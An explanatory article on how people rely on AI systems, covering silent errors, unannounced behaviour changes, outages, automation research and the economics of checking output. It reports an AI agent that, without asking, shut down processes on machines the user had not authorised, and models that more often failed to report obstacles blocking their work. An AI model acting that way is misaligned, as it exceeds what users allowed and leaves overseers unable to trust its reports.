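# User reliance on AI systems and the harms of sudden, unexplained failures

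## What reliance and unexplained failure mean

People now rely on AI systems for a good deal of their writing, searching, calculating and programming. Most of these systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece using patterns learned from a huge body of text. Users usually cannot see how the system produced an answer and can seldom predict which answers will be wrong. Researchers in psychology, computing, economics and medicine study when people accept outputs they should have checked, what they do after a failure, and how well they work once they no longer have the system.

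### Three failures one user could meet

An analyst who writes a market report every Monday might give a chatbot company filings, ask for a draft, edit it and send it by five o'clock.

One Monday the draft gives a competitor's operating profit as $412 million. That figure is in the filing, but it is for the previous year. The analyst could find the mistake only by checking the filing, and has no more reason to check this figure than the thirty others. A reader may notice it a month later, or nobody ever will. This is a silent error, a wrong output that looks right, so nothing prompts the user to check it. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, point out that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Users are a weak defence against silent errors because they have no signal to act on.

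Some weeks later, the chatbot begins to lose track of conversations, and by the tenth message its drafts no longer follow instructions from the second. This time the analyst notices the problem, but only as a pattern over several days. The system may have changed, but this week's filings may also be harder, or the analyst may have had bad luck. A behaviour change is an unannounced shift in how a deployed system responds after an update or a fault.

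Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a failure in products running on its Claude models in spring 2026. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and explained it on 23 April, four weeks after it began. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several layers of testing, and Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the problems users described. An earlier change, on 4 March, had cut the default amount of reasoning per answer. Anthropic announced that change in a dialog inside the product, but users still complained that the tool felt less intelligent.

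A single complaint that a model has got worse is weak evidence. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an exception, in which a botched upgrade in August 2025 degraded some of one model's responses for 56.5 hours. A user who suspects a change therefore has a real chance of being wrong and no way to find out.

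An outage is easier to recognise. The system is unavailable or too slow to use, so the analyst gets an error message, or a progress indicator that never finishes, and knows at once that there is no draft. The analyst cannot see the cause, or tell whether the wait will last ten minutes or all afternoon. Providers report outages on status pages, where they also post faults in quality. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists one such fault as "monitoring" on 12 September and "resolved" on 17 September. An entry like that confirms that the provider has noticed a problem, but it does little to help an analyst decide whether to wait or start writing by hand.

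Providers can also replace one of these failures with another. Anthropic made its 4 March change because long waits had made the screen appear frozen for some users. The change shortened the waits but made the answers somewhat worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a smaller version of the model handled the remaining questions once a user reached the usage limit. For someone on a deadline, that is probably better than a refusal, but a drop in quality is easier to miss.

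Any of the three can be a sudden, unexplained failure, meaning that the user gets no warning and no reason they can check. An outage that the provider announced a week earlier doesn't fit this definition and is only an inconvenience.

### Reliance is not trust

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or handing it a task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is a behaviour, whatever the person feels about the system. An analyst relies on AI when they paste a chatbot's summary into a report, or when they let an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of steps by itself) tidy the team's shared files.

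Users have less chance to check a task they hand over, because the damage can happen before they see any output. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a user who had authorised the deletion of three remote machines, numbered 1 to 3. The model did not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it targeted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead and shut down processes running there. It stopped when the user objected, but unsaved work on one machine may already have been lost.

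Trust is a user's willingness to be exposed to a system's mistakes because the user expects it to do well. It is an attitude, and behaviour can differ from it. Suppose an analyst once caught a chatbot inventing a figure and has since told colleagues not to believe its output. One day, with two people off sick and a report due in two hours, the analyst uses the chatbot anyway and has no time to check the result. The analyst relies on the chatbot almost completely despite trusting it little. Ibrahim and colleagues list motives that can lead to such reliance, including saving time and reducing workload. A user can also trust a system without relying on it. For example, a lawyer may think highly of a chatbot but never use it because a client's contract forbids it.

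*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the right advice. If a survey finds that trust fell after a well-publicised failure, people may have stopped using the system, or they may be using it as much as before.

### Too much and too little

Overreliance is relying on a system more than its performance on the task warrants, and underreliance is relying on it less than that. Researchers usually score both case by case. Raees and Papangelis, for example, count accepting incorrect advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as underreliance.

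The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the chatbot gets 95 of 100 figures right and the analyst copies all of them. Scored case by case, the analyst has over-relied five times. Judged by the tool's record, copying may be sensible for an internal memo and reckless for a filing with a regulator. The case-by-case score depends on hindsight, since the five wrong figures looked like the other 95 when the analyst copied them. But unlike a simple success rate, it reveals that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system can do well on average without showing any ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

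Small differences in scoring also matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on teams answering quiz questions with AI help, counts over-reliance only when people give up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. That count would exclude our analyst, because people who ask a chatbot for a first draft usually haven't worked out an answer of their own.

Overreliance and underreliance differ in their causes and can differ in their harms. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) attributes overreliance to a system failure that the user does not detect, and underreliance to the user's confidence in her own training and her peers. It ranks overreliance as worse in health care, where acting on a wrong answer can mean a wrong dose. That seems right as a default for dosing but less convincing as a general rule, because a nurse who dismisses a correct warning can also hurt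 a patient.

### Why a language model is opaque to its user

A system is opaque if its users cannot tell, from its workings or its output, why it succeeds or fails. A spreadsheet is not opaque, because someone who sees a wrong total can open the cell and find, for example, that the formula stops at row 40 while the data run to row 41.

A language model has no such cell. Its developer collects text and other data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists public internet pages, material from partner companies, and information from users and human trainers. Software then adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit that material, and further training favours the kinds of answer the developer wants. No programmer writes a rule for telling this year's profit from last year's, so when the model mixes them up, the analyst has no broken rule to find, and usually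 neither does the developer.

The finished product adds more components between the user and the model. In GPT-5, as OpenAI described it in August 2025, a router decided which of several models would answer each question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds standing instructions to whatever the user types. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing found no problem, Anthropic added a line to those instructions that limited the length of answers. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic itself could not foresee the line's effect, so customers had little hope of tracing it.

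A model can also give different answers to the same question, because at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software normally picks among them partly at random. A few good answers are therefore weak evidence that a prompt is reliable. Suppose a prompt goes wrong one time in 20, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of ten runs in a row without an error is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If an update doubles the error rate to one in ten, that chance is still about 35%. An analyst who tests a prompt ten times before relying on it, or retests it after a suspected change, could easily miss the errors or the change. This calculation also assumes that errors fall evenly across tasks, and in tests of AI systems they do not.

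People judge a human adviser by how an answer is worded, and a colleague who sounds hesitant is probably less sure. Wording is an unreliable cue with a language model, partly because of how developers train and test the models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students in a hard exam. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Training models to score well on such tests produces confident guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that models systematically overestimate the probability that they are correct, so even a stated confidence level can mislead.

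Kalai and colleagues say that these errors need not be mysterious, since they arise from ordinary statistical pressures. That explains why models make things up in general, but the analyst cannot use it to identify which of thirty figures is made up.

### Skill at the task and skill with the tool

The harm a failure does depends partly on two of the user's skills, which are easy to confuse. Task skill is the ability to do the work, or judge its quality, without AI. Skill with AI is the ability to choose suitable tasks for the tool, instruct it and check its output. A veteran analyst may know the industry thoroughly but give the chatbot vague instructions, or avoid using it for tasks it does well. A new recruit may write excellent prompts but not notice that a 60% profit margin is absurd for a supermarket. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams' skill at the quiz did not predict how well they used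 the AI.

The two overlap in checking, and people often turn to AI where their task skill is limited. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee who consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about supplies he does not know well. This is a sensible use, but his own knowledge is a poor check on many of the answers he gets.

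Deskilling is a lasting loss of task skill that a person once had. For example, a worker who used to reconcile accounts by hand may no longer be able to after three years with a chatbot. A new recruit who never learned to do it has not been deskilled, though the two may be equally stuck during an outage. To show deskilling, researchers must measure the same people before and after they start using AI. To show that a skill never formed, they must compare people who learned the work with AI to people who learned it without.

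A poor result on the day of an outage proves neither. Unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI help, can dip just because someone is out of practice or has arranged the whole working day around the tool, and it may recover within a week.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance in single decisions from a long habit of substituting AI for one's own judgment, and say that either problem can lead to deskilling. They concede that losing some skills hardly matters. Few people mind losing fast mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. They worry about language models because the skills at stake, such as writing and critical reasoning, are broad, and the models are not yet dependable enough to replace them.

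### How many people rely on AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their job every day and 32% used it at least a few times a week. The share using it at least a few times a year was 53%, up from 21% in 2023. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, compared with 8% to 17% in most other industries. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing. In both tasks, an error that gives no warning can end up in a finished document.

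Some people depend on AI tools much more than others, and averages hide this. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) used a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging time they did not spend. If the estimates are roughly right, a week-long outage would have little effect on most workers, but each person in that 9% would lose a working day or more.

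## Theory: how reliance changes the cost of a rare failure

As a system fails less often, each failure can do more harm, because the people who rely on it check it less and get less practice. Psychologists described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits long before chatbots existed, and economists and computer scientists have since modelled it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied the operators of automated industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

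Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may overshoot like a beginner, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy handling is causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which the next generation of operators would not have.

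Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so the job is harder than the one they used to do every day. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators responding to an alarm can't prepare this way.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging them.

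Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Chatbots do the opposite when they make errors without any sign that something is wrong.

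Not all of this carries over to office work. An analyst with a bad draft usually has hours to fix it, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. But the argument about lost practice applies to the analyst as much as to the plant operator.

### Out of the loop, misuse and disuse

Later researchers called the difficulty of taking over from automation the "out-of-the-loop performance problem." People who hand a task to automation lose track of its current state and may also lose the skill to do it, so they respond slowly or badly when the automation fails. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for about a day before running aground. People can lose track of a task much faster than they lose the skill to do it. An analyst who lets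 a chatbot assemble a report may still have all their skills that afternoon but not know where the report's figures came from.

People can fail to catch an automated system's errors in two related ways. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it is usually right, as when a writer sends a memo without rereading it because the spell-checker flagged nothing. Automation bias is favouring a system's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct, as when a writer lets the spell-checker replace a correct word with a wrong one.

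In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 5% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, there will be about 50 false alarms for each real one. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm will be right about 98% of the times it goes off, but they will miss nearly every fault. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has a similar weakness, because it appears beside every answer, right or wrong.

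Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for automating a job without regard to the effects on the people left in it, as Bainbridge's designer does. They warned that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

### When checking pays

A made-up example shows how even a careful user can end up letting more errors through. Suppose that checking an output takes $2 worth of the user's time and catches every error, and that an uncaught error costs $100. The expected cost of not checking is then $100 times the error rate, so checking pays only if the error rate is above 2%.

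At an error rate of 5%, the user should check every task, because a $2 check avoids an expected loss of $5. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, the same check avoids an expected loss of only $1, so a rational user stops checking. The expected cost per task falls from $2 to $1, but uncaught errors rise from 0 to 1 in 100 tasks.

That 1% is an average, and the system may do much worse on one type of task. Suppose one task in 25 is of a type where the system fails 20% of the time, while it fails about 0.2% of the time on the others. The average is still 1%, but not checking the error-prone tasks costs $20 each on average. A user who could identify those tasks could check only them and pay about 28 cents a task overall instead of $1. In practice, users have to guess how the system will do on other tasks from the answers they have seen, a process researchers call the human generalization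 function.

Checking also takes skill. If a user is so out of practice that a check catches only 30% of errors, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 6.7% ($2 divided by 30% of $100). The table gives the expected cost per task.

| Error rate | No check | Check that catches every error | Check that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $2 | $2.70 |
| 5% | $5 | $2 | $5.50 |
| 20% | $20 | $2 | $16 |

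Suppose an update pushes the error rate from 1% back up to 5%. A skilled user who notices should start checking again, but a user who has lost the skill should not, because checking would cost more than it saved. That user now pays $5 a task at an error rate that used to cost $2. Experiments that take AI help away can measure how much unassisted performance people really lose.

The example also assumes that the user pays for the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker whose stake in the result can differ from the employer's. They find that even fully rational workers may delegate more and check less than the employer would want. If an analyst would bear only $20 of the $100 loss, checking is worth the analyst's effort only above a 10% error rate. At 5%, the analyst saves $2 of effort and the employer loses $5. In the model, a small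 difference in checking ability can also lead two workers to behave very differently.

An employer could pay workers a bonus for accuracy, but a check changes the result only when the system has made an error. If a check costs a worker $2, then to make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each correct output would have to be $40 at an error rate of 5%, $200 at 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

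*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, also notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. As a system improves and its errors become rarer, inspectors could therefore catch a smaller share of them, even if they lose no skill. The paper adds that higher volume can outweigh better accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

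### Checking by degrees

A check can be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend looking for an error. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The worker should stop when another minute of looking is expected to save less than that minute is worth.

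Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, a repair at 10 minutes and an uncaught error at 600 minutes of somebody's time. The worker should then stop checking once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. That takes about nine minutes if the AI errs 5% of the time, and about four if it errs 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs go out with an error. A better AI therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the errors that reach the reader until its own error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate, the worker doesn't check at all, and any further improvement in the AI means fewer errors reach the reader.

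This result is more hopeful than the $2 example, in which a better system led to more uncaught errors. The results differ because Lijo's worker can check a little less, while the user in the $2 example can only check fully or not at all. Which assumption is closer to real work probably depends on the task. A reader can skim a memo, but it is hard to only partly look up a single figure in a filing.

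In Lijo's model, overestimating the AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. When the AI errs more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who underestimates the AI's reliability by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

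Lijo tested part of this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking drafts that contained nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. It also tended to check either all the figures or none. The test covered only one AI model, which was told the costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

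### Why a good record is weak evidence

Users can make these choices well only if they know the error rate, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. Suppose a user checks 100 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%. In the example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2%, so this record does not yet justify stopping. Getting the bound below 2% would take 149 checks without an error, and a system with a 1% error rate would produce that many correct outputs in a row only 22% of the time.

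The bound also holds only if future tasks resemble past ones and the system stays the same. In the example with the bad task type, a user has about a 45% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure of that type. If the user's work then shifts towards such tasks, the record is poor evidence of how often the system will fail. An update to the system can also suddenly make the record useless as evidence.

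Most users who notice no errors in 100 outputs have not checked them all, so they count any errors they missed as successes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of the reliability people were told to expect and the share of answers they have seen turn out right. Suppose a label gives a tool's accuracy as 90%, and a user gives that label the weight of ten answers. After 41 answers that all seem right, the user's estimate of the error rate has dropped from 10% to just under 2%, and in this example the user stops checking. The theory assumes that people learn after each answer whether it was right, but chatbot users often do not, so they may become confident on even weaker grounds.

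### The case for relying anyway

A user who stops checking may be making the right choice. In the example, stopping halved the cost per task, and a rule that required a check at a 1% error rate would waste $1 each time. Checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. People also make errors when they work by hand, so an AI system can be an improvement without being perfect.

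Average results can improve even when people put less effort into each task. Qi and Wang (2026) show in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that if workers judge an AI accurately, a more capable AI raises the joint output of worker and AI, because workers can put the effort they save into more projects. On this view, what critics call complacency may be a sensible use of limited attention.

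Maintaining a skill also takes time. An analyst who saves a day a week with AI and loses two days a year to outages gains far more than they lose, even if those two days go very badly. People have given up many skills without much regret. Few can do long division quickly, for example, but with dependable calculators they seldom need to.

This is a strong case, but it depends on users judging the system well. Qi and Wang find that if workers overrate an AI, a more capable one can lower joint performance over some range, because the workers withdraw too much effort. If they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly. Some evidence suggests that people do not divide their attention ideally. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to monitor an automated task in a flight simulation and found that participants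 using constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have.

Ibrahim and colleagues reject the calculator comparison because language models are less dependable than calculators and handle a wider range of tasks. Users who lose a skill by relying on a chatbot therefore can't safely depend on the chatbot to replace it. Someone whose critical thinking weakens may also get worse at evaluating information in general, including the chatbot's output. In the example, the catch rate would then fall on every type of task at once.

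The point about dependability gets weaker as models improve, and they have improved a great deal. Improvement does not weaken the point about breadth, but that point assumes that using AI weakens critical thinking, which needs to be measured. The tools also fail differently. A broken calculator usually shows a blank screen, and a working one that multiplies two numbers correctly can be trusted with the next two. A language model's success on one question is a much poorer guide to whether it will answer the next one correctly.

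### Adjusting reliance as evidence comes in

Users can check some of a model's answers and change how many they check over time. The review article *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) proposes that a system built around a language model should adjust how much it relies on the model as evidence about the model's performance accumulates. Engineers have long treated noisy sensors and faulty software this way. The review is mainly about robots and other automated systems, but much of its reasoning applies to a person using a chatbot.

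The review's rule for checking resembles the one in the $2 example, but it also accounts for the check's own errors. The review illustrates this with a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then a leading model, judged plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so its 100 checks would have stopped seven bad plans and blocked one good one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad plan would do.

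Samani and Atkeson also advise checking a random sample of outputs even when errors are rare, since a system that stops checking cannot detect when the model gets worse. They recommend estimating reliability again after every update, and giving older results less weight in case the model changes without notice. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), on AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps, adds that as errors become rare, occasional checks are useful less for catching them than for keeping the user's trust in line with the agent's actual performance.

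The evidence for adaptive reliance is promising but thin, and most of it comes from automated systems. One optimisation program queried a language model for suggestions more often when earlier suggestions had worked well. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those found by a program that relied on the model alone. To do the same, a person would have to keep a record of checks and outcomes, which few people do for a chatbot.

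Spot checks are also slow to reveal a change. Suppose the user in the $2 example checks one output in ten, at an average cost of 20 cents a task, and the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%. The user will need about 200 tasks on average to find the first error, and by then about nine others will have gone undetected, at a cost of $900. Even then, one error may not convince the user that anything has changed.

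When even one error would be unacceptable, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that blocks such errors no matter how often the model makes them. In the blocks experiment, a separate program tested each plan against the rules and could stop every invalid one. An analyst could use a script to compare every figure in a draft with the company's filing, but no such script can check whether the draft draws the right conclusion from those figures.

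## Tests of whether users can foresee AI failures

In the $2 example, a user who could pick out the error-prone tasks saved most of the cost. To find out whether real users could do this, some researchers look for patterns in a system's errors that a user could learn. Others ask people to predict which questions a system will get wrong. Both kinds of test matter because a pattern can help users decide what to check only if they notice it.

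### Easy questions were not safe

Trusting easy work and checking hard work is a rule that works less well with language models than with people. Language models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, an unevenness often called the jagged frontier. The rule works fairly well with people. For example, an accountant who can combine the accounts of four subsidiaries can almost certainly add up a column of figures.

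*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, the last built openly by a scientific collaboration. Five kinds of question required the models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and make practical edits such as shortening the talks in a conference agenda. The researchers wrote 15 wordings for each kind of question because users phrase requests differently.

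They also surveyed people, most of them not experts, to learn how hard each question was for people. For each kind of question, they looked for a simple feature that tracked what the participants found hard. For anagrams it was the number of letters, and for sums it was the number of times a person has to carry a digit. They then converted these features to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. Turning "efe" into "fee" scored 18, and turning "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scored 50.

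Nearly all the models got fewer answers right as the questions got harder for humans, so users are correct to expect more mistakes on hard questions. But the models still made errors on easy ones. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

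Models would also be safe to use on hard questions if they declined to answer them. Early models often produced output that no reader would take for an answer, which was useless but did little harm. Later models nearly always answered and were not much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, an early model might get 20 right and 10 wrong, and give no usable answer to the other 70. A later model might get 60 right and 35 wrong, and decline five. The later model gives three times as many right answers, but its user has 35 wrong answers to catch instead of 10. Each answer it gives is also slightly less likely to be right (60 out of 95, or 63%, compared with 20 out of 30, or 67%). This is roughly what Zhou and colleagues meant by "less reliable" in their title, which is easy to misread because the newer models got more questions right.

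The researchers then asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were right, wrong or not an answer, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were hard. They caught errors reliably only in easy sums and in anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking takes little effort. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which users could safely rely on the models. The models still made mistakes on easy questions and seldom declined to answer hard ones, and people missed many of the errors on both.

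These results are dated because the study left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, both of which are common today. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that some newer models still had the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happened.

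Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that the mismatch might shrink over time, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the Zhou study from Universitat Politècnica de València. Many particular gaps have closed, some very fast. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) listed unfamiliar reasoning puzzles among the areas where people kept a clear advantage, noting that leading AI systems had scored under 5% on one set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, when it came out in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

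If a user memorises a list of things AI cannot do, much of it will soon be wrong. Users also cannot tell from a high average score whether a request that worked today will work again tomorrow.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of repeatability in AI agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general office-type tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings.

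Repeating the tasks can show that two agents with the same average success rate differ in how predictable their failures are. For example, two agents might both succeed 80% of the time on the same ten tasks. One always succeeds at eight of them and always fails at the other two, so its users can learn which two to avoid. The other succeeds four times out of five at every task, so its users can't tell which attempts will fail.

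The researchers' consistency score measures this difference. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

No model did well on this measure. Agents that could complete a task often failed on another attempt. In the example, the second agent is almost certain to complete any given task at least once in five tries, but has only a 33% chance of completing it all five times. Someone who watches a successful demonstration learns that the agent can do the task, but not how often it will fail.

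Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can tackle a task in more ways and so vary more from one attempt to the next. Results still varied when the researchers switched off, where they could, the random choice between possible next words. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers, which an ordinary user cannot see or control.

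Consistency was low partly because the tasks were hard. An agent that succeeds in 95% of all its attempts must score at least 0.81 for consistency, however its failures are spread, and one that succeeds in 99% must score at least 0.96. Consistency must therefore improve on any set of tasks that agents come close to mastering. This helps users with routine work, but they probably give better agents harder tasks, where consistency can be low again.

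The researchers also reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Some models lost much more accuracy than others when the wording changed, and the latest models handled the changes only modestly better. But most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools time out, return errors or use different names for the same data. People might expect the opposite, because a person would find a broken tool far more disruptive than a reworded request.

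Users have trouble learning from a model's failures when its answers depend on how a question is worded. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly. A user who sees only the wrong answer might conclude that the model can't add, while one who sees only the correct answer might start using it as a calculator. Rewording the question takes little effort, but users have a reason to do it only if they know that the first answer was wrong.

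Across all these measures, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose quickly. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the office-type tasks. They used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and did not test the GPT-6 models, so their figures may not hold for the newest agents. Nor does a higher benchmark score mean that the problem has been solved.

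### Task length as a warning

Users can treat a task's length as a rough warning of failure. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks, mostly in software work, take a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Margondai and colleagues report that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also cite Ord (2025), who found that METR's data fit a model in which the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer.

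In the simplest version of that model, the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. If it completes half of all eight-hour tasks, its success rate is 80% on tasks that take about two and a half hours and reaches 99% only on tasks that take about seven minutes. An agent that can complete many day-long tasks may therefore still be too unreliable to leave alone with a half-hour job where an error would be serious.

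Task length helps users decide how closely to watch an agent, though they cannot tell from it which task will fail. Short tasks can fail too, as the Zhou anagrams show. Length also interacts with difficulty in ways users may not expect. The agents Rabanser and colleagues tested varied more between attempts in how much work they did on the harder office-type tasks. As difficulty rose, some models became more consistent and others less.

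### Whether a system's confidence is any guide

An AI system could make its failures easier to foresee by giving useful estimates of its own confidence. These estimates can be well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They can also have good discrimination, meaning that right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones.

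An analyst who receives 100 figures, 80 of them right, needs discrimination more than calibration. A system that gives every figure 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst cannot tell which 20 to correct. If the system instead gives the right figures 95% and the wrong ones 70%, it is badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but an analyst who has learned how it behaves can find every error by checking only the figures marked 70%.

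Margondai and colleagues summarise 2024 research in which language models tended to state 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Anthropic's, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. The models' ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than incorrect ones improved in customer service, but not noticeably on office-type tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This suggests that stated confidence is now a better guide to how often an agent fails than to which of its outputs to check.

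Errors in a test can distort these results. Of the 50 customer-service tasks in the original set, 24 had flaws such as a wrong answer key or unclear instructions. If an agent is confident and correct but the key is wrong, the test counts the agent as overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks for their main results, and the agents looked considerably better calibrated on those than on the full set.

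The confidence ratings came from asking each agent to assess itself after it had finished. The study did not examine what people do with such ratings. A rating can help only if the user sees it and checks the work when the rating is low, and someone in a hurry may do neither.

Users can also judge an agent's work by what it reports about problems it encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

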